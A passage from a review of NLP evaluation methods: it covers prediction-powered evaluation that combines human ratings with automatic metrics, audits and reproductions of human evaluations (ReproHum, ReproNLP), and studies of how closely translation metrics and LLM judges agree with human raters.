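Researchers can also combine a small set of human ratings with a large set of scores from an automatic metric. If the human-rated items are a random sample, their ratings can correct the metric's bias, which a larger test set would not remove. Gao and colleagues call this prediction-powered evaluation, after a general statistical method.

In the simplest form of this method, researchers average the metric's difference between the two systems over all items. For each item that people have rated, they subtract the metric's difference from the human one, and they add the average of these corrections to the metric's overall result. Suppose the new system leads by an average of 4 points on the metric over 10,000 items, but on 200 rated items its average lead is 3 points smaller in the human ratings than on the metric. The corrected lead is 4 −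 3 = 1 point.

The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the metric is, but the correction adds noise of its own. If the metric follows human ratings poorly, the result can be less precise than the human ratings alone. Researchers therefore give the metric a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (average metric difference on all items) + average on rated items of (human difference − λ × metric difference)

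A weight of 0 ignores the metric, and a weight of 1 gives the simple form. Gao and colleagues average the metric over the unrated items only, which comes to the same thing once the weight is adjusted. With the best weight, the variance is

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × u/(n + u))

where n is the number of rated items, u is the number of unrated ones, σ² is the variance of the human differences between items, and r is the correlation between the human and metric differences. The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance with human ratings alone. When there are many more unrated items than rated ones, u/(n + u) is close to 1, and the variance becomes σ²(1 − r²)/n. This is what n/(1 − r²) human ratings would give without the metric.

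| Correlation r | Effective size of the human sample | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 times | 64% |

The weight matters a lot. If human and metric differences have equal variance and r is 0.3, the variance of the simple form is 40% higher than that of human ratings alone.

Gao and colleagues used r², averaged over all pairs of systems, to estimate how many human ratings each metric would save on their six datasets.

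| Dataset | Metric that saved most | Its saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 4.3% |

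All the winners are learned metrics, and the two CometKiwi models do not need a reference translation. GEMBA, an LLM judge, was tested on the last three datasets and saved 6% to 9%. Metrics cost almost nothing to run, but the savings are modest. Even the largest, 18.6%, would make 170 human ratings only as informative as about 209.

The savings are small because they depend on how closely a metric's scores match human ratings of individual texts, not of whole systems. For Chinese to English, one version of MetricX had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average scores for the systems, the highest of 31 metrics, yet it saved only 6.4% of ratings and ranked eighth on that measure. Averaging over many texts hides a metric's errors on individual texts, as it does with human raters.

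Correcting the metric with human ratings is still much safer than relying on the metric alone. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores without human ratings, only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference in human ratings. With the correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were narrower than those calculated from human ratings alone.

Very small samples of human ratings need extra care, because researchers must estimate the best weight from those same ratings. In simulations with 20 rated items and two equally good systems, a standard test wrongly found a significant difference up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which compares the observed result with results obtained by randomly flipping the sign of each item's difference, kept this error rate close to 5%.

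The method also takes the human ratings as its standard, so the correction can only move a metric towards the raters' average opinion, including any bias they share. Gao and colleagues did not model disagreement between raters.

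## Audits and repeated studies: how human evaluation is done in practice

Readers need to know how many raters took part in a human evaluation, how many outputs they judged and what question they answered to decide how far to trust it. Published papers often leave these details out. Researchers have studied the problem through audits, in which they check what papers report about their human evaluations, and reproductions, in which they repeat an evaluation with new raters to see whether the result holds.

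### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) audited 165 papers from two decades of the main natural language generation conferences. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues read the available definitions and questions and judged that these names stood for only 71 distinct qualities. Researchers had also used the same name for different qualities. "Fluency", for example, had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured.

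These counts are rough. When nine coders independently classified the qualities in ten other papers, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.12, or 0.25 among the five who agreed best. Agreement was low partly because the coders, like any other reader, often had to guess what a paper had measured.

### The 2026 audit

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked at more recent work on a larger scale, starting with 9,172 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at ACL and four related conferences. They focused on long-form generation, which they defined as free-form text such as summaries, stories and dialogue, excluding translation and computer code.

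A keyword search reduced the set to 8,408 papers. Three language models then voted on which papers studied long-form generation, leaving 3,620, and which of those also had a human evaluation, leaving 1,891. Mei and colleagues sampled 356 of these from conferences in 2024 and 2025. The coders read the sample, excluded 72 papers that did not qualify, and coded the other 284 by hand.

The coders looked for 20 items that help a reader understand or repeat an evaluation. Four concern the task, nine the collection of ratings and seven the analysis. A paper got credit for giving any information about an item. The table shows some of the results.

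| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
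| Use of a power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, although Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16. Only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20.

When few papers mention a step, the other researchers may have skipped it or taken it without reporting it. Only 6% of papers mentioned filtering the ratings, but some of the others may have discarded bad ratings without saying so. No paper mentioned a power analysis, and it is more likely that researchers didn't do one than that they left it out, since they would have had good reason to mention it.

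Among papers that gave the figures, the median study had three raters and 170 rated outputs. The number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040. Even with 170 independent judgements, a study would usually fail to detect a true preference of 55%, so many of these evaluations were probably too small to distinguish similar systems. Papers rarely reported any measure of uncertainty, so few readers would have noticed this problem.

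Long-form generation papers grew from about 30% of all papers in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while long-form papers with a human evaluation stayed near 20% of all papers. The counts imply that the share of long-form papers with a human evaluation fell from 61% to 43%. A separate survey by Yang and colleagues also found 43% for text-generation papers in 2025. The number of long-form papers with a human evaluation still roughly doubled, from 446 to 872, because the conferences published many more papers.

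The trend depends on the language models' classifications, which were wrong for a fifth of the papers that the coders read. Mei and colleagues also checked 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for having no human evaluation, and found that three of the 50 did have one. Such errors would distort the trend only if they were more common in some years than in others.

The hand coding also has limits. Mei and colleagues tested their three assistant coders on five papers against answers agreed by the two lead authors. On yes-or-no questions, they report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 in one place, but 73% and 0.54 in another, apparently for the same test. After that, one person coded each paper, and a lead author checked a random sample of 105. Small differences between items in the table therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain why so few papers reported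 any uncertainty.

The audit also covered only the first human evaluation in each paper, and 135 of the 356 sampled papers came from one conference, ACL 2024. It excluded translation, and therefore WMT, whose ratings many other researchers have reanalysed.

### Trying to repeat published evaluations

Missing details also make an evaluation hard to repeat. ReproHum, a project with British public funding and partner laboratories in several countries, aimed to find out which features of a human evaluation make its results reproducible. It planned to have two laboratories repeat each of a set of published experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that they could use few experiments.

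| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of two leading NLP venues, 2018 to 2022 | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Full details available for at least one experiment | 15 |

The first cut removed papers that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have required paying raters more than about $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of the 116, Belz and colleagues could not tell how many people had taken part.

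Writing to the authors helped only a little. Many had been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers could not share information for business reasons. The replies also showed that some "expert" raters were graduate students or the authors' colleagues. This makes the 2026 audit harder to interpret, because half of the papers that described their raters called them experts.

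Belz and colleagues chose six experiments that varied in the number of raters, their training or expertise, and the difficulty of the task. While preparing to repeat them, they found flaws in all but one:

- errors in the published figures, which made systems look better or worse than they were
- a number of rated items that did not match the authors' files
- items shown in a fixed order because an attempt to randomise them had failed
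- raters who had done very different amounts of work, although the paper reported equal amounts
- attention checks for only some raters, with the earlier work of those who failed left in the data
- a preferred rater's answers used in place of an average

Some of these flaws are much worse than others, since a wrong score can reverse a result but a wrong item count may not affect it. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. The experiments came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them, so the typical study may well be worse.

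The project then changed its design so that two laboratories repeated each experiment after the organisers had standardised it and corrected any flaws. The main test became whether the two new studies agreed with each other, though the laboratories still compared their results with the original ones.

### One evaluation repeated

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of systems that explain why a claim is true or false. One system was trained only to produce explanations, and the other was also trained to judge the claims. In each study, three raters ranked the two systems' explanations and a human-written one from 1 (best) to 3 by how well they covered the important points, with ties allowed. The original raters were colleagues of the original researchers and had experience of fact-checking. The new raters were doctoral students with similar experience,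 who ranked explanations of 40 of the same claims.

| Average rank (lower is better) | Human-written | System that also judged claims | System that only explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters, same 40 claims | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| New raters | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| New rater 1 | 1.43 | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| New rater 2 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| New rater 3 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

The three came in the same order in the repeated study, and the gap between the two systems barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20. All three average ranks were worse the second time, probably because the original raters gave more ties. Three explanations ranked 1, 2 and 3 have an average rank of 2, and ties for a better place lower that average. The overall average was 1.68 in the original study and 1.81 in the repeated one.

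The result held even though raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha on these claims was about 0.27 for the original raters and 0.35 for the new raters. The second new rater preferred one system to the human explanations, and the third saw almost no difference between the two systems. With only three raters, replacing one could have changed the size of the gap considerably. Both groups ranked explanations of the same claims, so the repeat could not show whether the result would hold for other claims.

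### Results from ReproNLP

This repeat was part of the 2024 round of ReproNLP, a yearly event in which teams repeat NLP evaluations. Belz and Thomson (2024) summarise that round in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. The next round produced eight more repeats, covering six experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that this round was probably the last in the series.

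The organisers measure how much a system's score varies between studies with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. For two studies, this is almost exactly the difference between the scores divided by their average, once the scale is shifted to start at zero. In one experiment, a system scored 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. After the shift, these scores are 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so the coefficient is 26%. The organisers call values up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and anything higher poor.

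| What raters judged | Average variation | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1% | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 4% | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Whether sentences kept their meaning in a new style | 30% | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 34% | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
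| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 59% | 1 of 3 |

In five of the eight repeated studies, every pair of systems came out in the same order as in the original. In the readability experiment, the new raters were stricter with all three sets of questions and answers but ranked them in the same order.

Two of the failures are serious. In the experiment on sentences in a new style, five of the six sets of outputs had originally scored within 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so some changes of order were to be expected. But the set with the highest original score, 90.3, fell to 45.8 in the repeat and came last. In the experiment on definitions, the original two raters agreed that there were errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions. The two new raters put the figures at 57%, 51% and 54%, which hardly separates the systems.

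The third failure could easily be due to chance. Two laboratories compared the same pair of summarisation systems and reached opposite conclusions, but the systems' average ranks differed by only 0.03 in the repeat that reversed the original order.

The organisers also gave language models the tasks on which human studies had disagreed. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, much closer to the original raters' figures than to the new raters'. This supports the original result, unless the models and the original pair of raters made the same mistakes.

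The results from 2023 to 2025 cover 26 evaluations of single qualities. By the organisers' standards, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. Reproducibility tended to be higher in studies with more raters and in those that offered few possible answers. Seven of the nine lowest variations came from tasks with at most three options. The two highest came from tasks in which raters had to count things in a text, such as facts that contradicted the data.

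Comparisons between outputs also had less variation than direct scores, at 16% against 23% on average. Part of this difference comes from the method itself, because strict raters can lower every system's score on a rating scale but can't make every system lose a comparison. The experiments also differed in many ways at once, so these patterns don't show what would happen if researchers changed only one feature of a study.

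The sample probably also makes the field look better than it is. Every experiment came from authors who agreed to take part and supplied detailed information, and the audits suggest that most published evaluations are less well documented.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced the most developed remedy for missing details, a standard form usually known as HEDS. Researchers fill in one sheet for each experiment, and most questions are multiple-choice so that the answers are easy to compare. The questions cover the system, the raters, the quality being evaluated and how raters respond. ReproNLP's organisers used the categories of a later version, HEDS 3.0, to look for features that reproducible experiments shared.

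HEDS has clearly helped researchers organise and compare reproductions, but it is less certain whether filling in the form improves a new evaluation. In their 2023 study, Belz and colleagues found that authors could believe they had answered every question when their descriptions could still be misread. They suggest having an outsider fill in the sheet from the paper, which would show what information is missing. Mei and colleagues add that reviewers rarely check whether authors' checklists are accurate. They found little change in reporting between 2023 and 2025, though they did not record which papers had used a datasheet.

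Mei and colleagues make a less demanding suggestion. Their sample paragraph covers most of their criteria, which weakens the excuse that conference papers have no room for such details.

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding raters and planned analysis before collecting any data. This would make it harder to choose a favourite rater's answers after seeing the results, and would give researchers a reason to calculate statistical power in advance. It would not catch a wrongly copied score or faulty randomisation. Neither audit measured how often researchers preregister or whether doing so improves their results.

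Automation is better suited to preventing slips of that kind. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, argue that many mistakes arise because researchers run experiments by hand, and that software should do as much of the work as practical. A program that assigns items to raters and calculates the scores can still contain a bug, but other researchers can inspect and rerun it.

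Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, blames a research culture that undervalues careful experiments, and would start by changing how journals review papers. Reviewers could, for instance, reject a human evaluation submitted without its instructions and individual ratings.

A complete record of an experiment does not guarantee that a second group of raters will agree with the first. Two laboratories with the same instructions and materials reached opposite conclusions about summaries. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) point out in *Natural Language Generation* that human evaluations may be hard to reproduce partly because text quality is inherently hard to quantify. A complete record would help researchers distinguish this difficulty from a mistake in the experiment.

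### An undocumented yardstick

The reality-check argument depends on careful human evaluation, but readers cannot tell whether an evaluation was careful if its methods are not documented. If raters in such a study prefer the old system but the new one scores higher on a metric, the metric may be wrong, or the raters may have seen the outputs in a biased order.

The same uncertainty affects the evidence against metrics in general, because researchers test metrics by comparing them with human ratings. Belz and colleagues observe that we can't know how reliable the metrics are without knowing how reliable the ratings are. Random errors in the ratings make a metric look worse than it is, while errors that raters and the metric share, such as scoring confident prose too highly, make it look better. Poor human evaluation could therefore make the case against metrics seem stronger or weaker than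 it is.

A few well-documented studies with their individual ratings available are therefore better evidence about progress than many brief reports that raters preferred the new system. The flaws in human evaluation don't justify trusting metrics by default. Reiter suspects that experiments with metrics may be just as flawed as those with people.

Average ratings from different studies, like error counts, cannot be compared directly. In the readability experiment, average scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale even though the texts were the same. A researcher who compared an old system's score from the first study with a new system's score from the second could mistake stricter raters for a decline in quality.

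## Correlation studies: how closely metrics and LLM judges follow human ratings

To decide whether to trust a metric, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same texts, a test called meta-evaluation. They can compare average scores for each system (the system level) or scores for individual outputs, such as the translation of one paragraph (the segment level). Close agreement gives them a reason to use the metric on texts that nobody has rated, but the measured agreement depends on the statistic they choose and the systems they include.

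### Three ways to measure a match

Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a metric score, y is the human rating of the same system or text, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

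The other two measures use only the order of the scores. For every pair of systems, researchers check whether the one with the higher metric score also has the higher human rating. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs where the two orders agree. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share where they disagree, so if there are no ties, an accuracy of 75% means a tau of 0.5.

Suppose raters and a metric score five systems, one of which is very weak.

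| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 31 |
| B | 81 | 33 |
| C | 82 | 30 |
| D | 83 | 32 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

| Measure | All five systems | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 50% |

The metric's scores don't reflect the order of the four good systems, yet its correlation is almost perfect because it separates the bad system, E, from the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this effect in real translation data and warned that such outliers often make researchers too confident in a metric. Measures of order are less sensitive to the outlier but still affected by it, since four of the seven pairs that the metric orders correctly include E.

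A metric can also rank systems well while scoring single outputs badly. Suppose the true quality of translations has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric's random error on one translation has a standard deviation of 20. The metric's correlation with true quality on single translations is then 10/√(10² + 20²), or 0.45. Averaging over 400 translations reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1 point. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation at the system level is 3/√(3² + 1²), or 0.95. Such a metric could help a company choose a translation system but not decide which translations need correcting.

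The system-level figure holds only if the metric has no bias towards particular systems. A bias with a standard deviation of 3 points would lower the figure to 0.69, and even an unlimited number of translations would then raise it only to 0.71.

At the segment level, researchers should also compare only outputs for the same input. Otherwise a metric can score well just by detecting that some inputs are harder than others. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition that followed this rule by calculating each measure separately for every question and averaging the results.

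### Three tests from ACL 2023

Three papers at ACL 2023 compared metrics with careful human judgements or with practical results, and the metrics did badly in all three.

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Judgments* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics with human judgments of medical research summaries. The summaries came from systems entered in a public competition, which had to combine the findings of several studies, some contradictory, into one conclusion. People judged several qualities of the summaries and also chose between pairs. The metrics did not capture these qualities, and in many cases their rankings of the systems were negatively correlated with the raters' rankings. A ranking of a few systems can be reversed by chance, so this is better evidence that the metrics were uninformative than that they were reliably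 wrong.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between two long answers to a question and explain their choices. No existing metric predicted the experts' preferences. Some metrics followed narrower qualities, such as coherence, so a metric may be useful for judging one aspect of an answer even if it fails as an overall score.

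Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2023) tested metrics against task success instead of human ratings in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*. They passed translated sentences to programs that answered questions, tracked what a user wanted in a dialogue, or turned requests into a formal language, then checked whether the metrics' scores for individual translations predicted success in the task. The correlation was negligible for every metric, including COMET. Even an ideal metric would not have predicted every result, because a program may succeed with a clumsy translation if the important name survives, and fail with a good one for reasons unrelated to the translation. But the finding shows that a high score for a single sentence did not guarantee that the next program could use it.

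These studies support the first premise of the reality-check argument, that metrics miss qualities people care about. But they predate the common use of LLM judges, and translation metrics in particular have changed a great deal since.

### Translation metrics at WMT25 and WMT26

BLEU did better than the neural metric COMET in 2025, although WMT's yearly tests had seemed to settle which metrics were best for translation. In the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) had told researchers to "Stop Using BLEU" because neural metrics were "better and more robust".

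In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared metrics and LLM judges with human ratings in 16 language pairs, using output from around 20 translation systems for each. At the system level, they used a softer version of pairwise accuracy that also considers certainty, so a metric loses credit for ranking one system above another with high confidence when the human ratings don't clearly favor either. At the segment level, they counted how often a metric ranked two translations of the same text as the raters did, including ties. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

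| Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, an LLM judge using the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as a judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, which compares word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

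The top LLM judges were better than any other method at comparing systems, but most did worse than simple metrics on individual translations. GPT-4.1 even did slightly worse than a control that could not check accuracy because it did not see the source text. No method got much more than half of the individual comparisons right. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain these results, but they note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied.

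Lavie and colleagues could test one possible cause, tuning. Some developers had used metrics such as COMET to train their translation systems or choose between candidate translations. When they kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's changed only from 0.770 to 0.769. Tuning can therefore explain why COMET scored lower than BLEU, a metric from 2002, but not why it failed to clearly outperform it.

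The quality of the references also mattered. In three language pairs, raters placed the human reference well below the best systems. BLEU, chrF and similar metrics scored about 0.15 lower on these pairs than on pairs with excellent references. Many LLM judges that did not use the reference scored higher. The two groups contain different languages, so bad references may not be the only reason.

Lavie and colleagues also found that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points was enough for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. A gap of 3.0 points was needed for the same confidence that human raters would see a significant difference. Many published gains in BLEU fall between those two figures, so human raters may not see a significant difference even when the difference in BLEU is statistically significant.

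The WMT26 results came out in October 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the official scores for eight translation directions.

| Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly, an LLM judge using Llama 3.3 | 0.884 | 0.510 |
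| COMET | 0.862 | 0.610 |

The strongest LLM judges now led at both levels, which may reflect better models, but the test had also changed. The segment-level figure was a Pearson correlation of score differences, so it cannot be compared with the 2025 figure. WMT (2026) also planned to use edited machine translations or synthetic texts as references instead of human translations written from scratch, which could hurt metrics that rely on references.

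The choice of model still matters a great deal. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, the judge that used Llama 3.3 averaged 0.697 across the two levels, below the 0.746 of chrF, a conventional metric. This contradicts their statement that all the LLM-based methods clearly beat conventional metrics.

### LLM judges on other tasks

Translation is unusually well studied, and a judge that does well on it may fail on other tasks. In *LLMs instead of human judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with human judgements. According to a summary by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), no model was consistently the best, and the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Showing a model examples or asking it to reason step by step helped only sometimes. The closer match with non-experts is a concern because non-experts often miss errors in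 fluent text.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements for a similar test in many languages. Language models answered open-ended requests, such as writing a news article about a new shopping complex, and summarised customer reviews written in several languages. LLM judges then received the same instructions as the human raters and scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how well it followed the request, how natural it sounded and how coherent it was. For summaries, they scored faithfulness and coverage instead of how well the answer followed the request.

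The judging test covered open-ended answers in 10 languages and summaries in 14. Kocmi and colleagues found substantial variation between tasks and languages, and concluded that the reliability of evaluation is a persistent problem. Researchers who have checked a judge only in English therefore need to check it again before using it in Hindi or Czech.

### Agreement with people and agreement between people

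An LLM judge can't be expected to agree perfectly with human raters who disagree among themselves. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout and colleagues therefore tested whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose or fell when a model's ratings replaced one set of human ratings. They used ESA scores from WMT25 in 44 combinations of language pair and type of text.

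| Model | Agreed with raters more than raters agreed with each other | No significant difference | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 13 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 9 | 32 |

The best of the four models did about as well as a second rater or better in about half of the cases, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the levels of agreement are equal. It did best on literary texts, where it beat human agreement in 4 of 12 language pairs and fell short in 6.

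The models had particular trouble identifying minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that models and people marked in translations from WMT 2023. They used the F1 score, which is high only when each set of marks contains few errors missing from the other. For minor errors, F1 was 0.33 between two people and 0.12 to 0.17 between a model and a person. The gap was narrower for major errors, with F1 at 0.45 between two people and 0.31 to 0.43 between a model and a person. This weakness will matter more as translations improve, because good systems will differ mostly in their minor errors.

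Almaghout and colleagues used one prompt and ran the open-weight models with little or no reasoning. None of the four models was among the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026, so the results probably underestimate what a current judge can do.

### The case for replacing raters

The strongest results for LLM judges come from researchers who designed the whole procedure carefully. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. They used the marks from two of the linguists as the standard and measured how well the third linguist, other people and automatic methods matched it. Their method, ORBIT, gives a model detailed instructions and a few examples marked by experts. In its strongest form, three models mark the errors and another combines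 their answers.

| Who or what marked the errors | Match with experts' error marks (F1) | Picked the better translation |
|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| ORBIT, combining three models | 52.1% | 69.3% |
| Russian speakers with no translation training | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| xCOMET, a learned metric | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| WMT's raters | 20.6% | 42.7% |

ORBIT found errors about as well as a professional, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. It found 82% of the severe errors the experts marked, compared with 65% for the third linguist. It was less accurate than the linguist at choosing the better translation, but both accuracy percentages have a margin of error of about 5 points because they are based on 300 pairs.

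Popov and colleagues chose among designs using the same 600 translations, which probably inflates the final result. They reduced this risk by testing a simpler version of ORBIT in five other language directions, where several of the same design choices helped. The prompt also needed good examples, since examples taken from WMT's ordinary ratings made the judge slightly worse at finding errors than no examples.

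These results seem to conflict with those of Almaghout and colleagues, who found that people matched each other's error marks better than models did. Popov and colleagues used newer models and a more elaborate method, but differences between the human raters may also explain part of the discrepancy. WMT's raters found only 12% of the errors that the linguists marked. They also picked the better translation less than half the time, probably because raters who mark few errors leave many pairs tied. A judge that finds real errors will score poorly against ratings that omit them.

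Consistency is another argument for LLM judges, although it doesn't establish accuracy, since a program that gave every translation the same score would be perfectly consistent. Zheng and colleagues had ten annotators with training in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and ran their own LLM judge, TransRubric, ten times on each. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points for the people and 3.3 for the judge. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures differences between ten people and the second measures variation across repeated runs of one judge.

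The accuracy test is more informative. TransRubric chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, while the ten human annotators averaged 54.7% and the best reached 61.3%. The reference answers came from experts who had revised the annotators' own scores, which should have favoured the annotators. Neither TransRubric nor the annotators did much better than chance on these pairs, so the result shows that TransRubric could match an ordinary annotator on a hard task, but not that either was reliable.

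Models may not need to be large to judge translations well. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can match human judgements of translation systems more closely than human annotators match each other. Researchers can run such models on their own computers, so they can evaluate private texts without sharing them.

### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

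Beating the agreement between people is easier than it sounds. Suppose each human rating is the text's true quality plus random error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.36. A perfect metric would have no random error of its own, so its correlation with one rater would be √0.36, or 0.60. In general,

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √(correlation between two raters)

A metric that has a correlation of only 0.7 with true quality would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with a rater whose own correlation with true quality is 0.6. This is higher than the correlation of 0.36 between two such raters, although the metric captures only about half of the variation in quality. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other and still have serious faults.

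This happened most clearly where human ratings were poor. Almaghout and colleagues also tested 70 language pairs with MQM ratings. When neither language was English, three of the four models agreed with raters significantly more than the raters agreed among themselves, but mainly because the raters' own agreement was low. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between two rounds of human ratings was near zero or negative, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers suspect one round was faulty and suggest using LLM judges to find such problems. They caution against treating these cases as evidence that models can replace people.

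Noisy ratings also make good judges harder to tell apart. In the example, a perfect metric reaches a correlation of 0.60, and one with a true correlation of 0.9 reaches 0.54. A small test might not detect this gap. Averaging the ratings of four people would raise the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.83. Collecting a single rating per item, as advised, works well for ranking systems but is therefore less suitable for testing how well a metric judges individual texts.

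### Errors that judges share

The formula assumes that human errors are random and unrelated to the judge's errors. When human raters and the judge make the same errors, such as giving high marks to confident falsehoods, the correlation rises instead.

LLM judges can also share errors that people do not make. At WMT25, many systems that should have translated English into Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic instead. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that this affected 60% of the translations. Human raters consistently scored these translations zero, and their agreement with one another was above 0.90. Although instructed to do the same, the LLM judges gave them high scores because the meaning was correct, so their agreement with the raters was negative. Combining several judges would not have helped, since they made the same mistake.

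Lavie and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested how well each method could identify disastrous translations, those a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, a second rater achieved an F1 score of 98%, and the best automatic methods achieved 84%. The 84% is unimpressive because the control, which never saw the translations, achieved 76%. When most of the translations are disastrous, flagging all of them produces a high score.

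LLM judges may also have stylistic biases. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, cites evidence that they may penalise creative solutions in literary translation, and that reference-free metrics give higher scores to literal renderings of idioms. Developers who used such judges to choose between systems could end up with accurate but dull translations.

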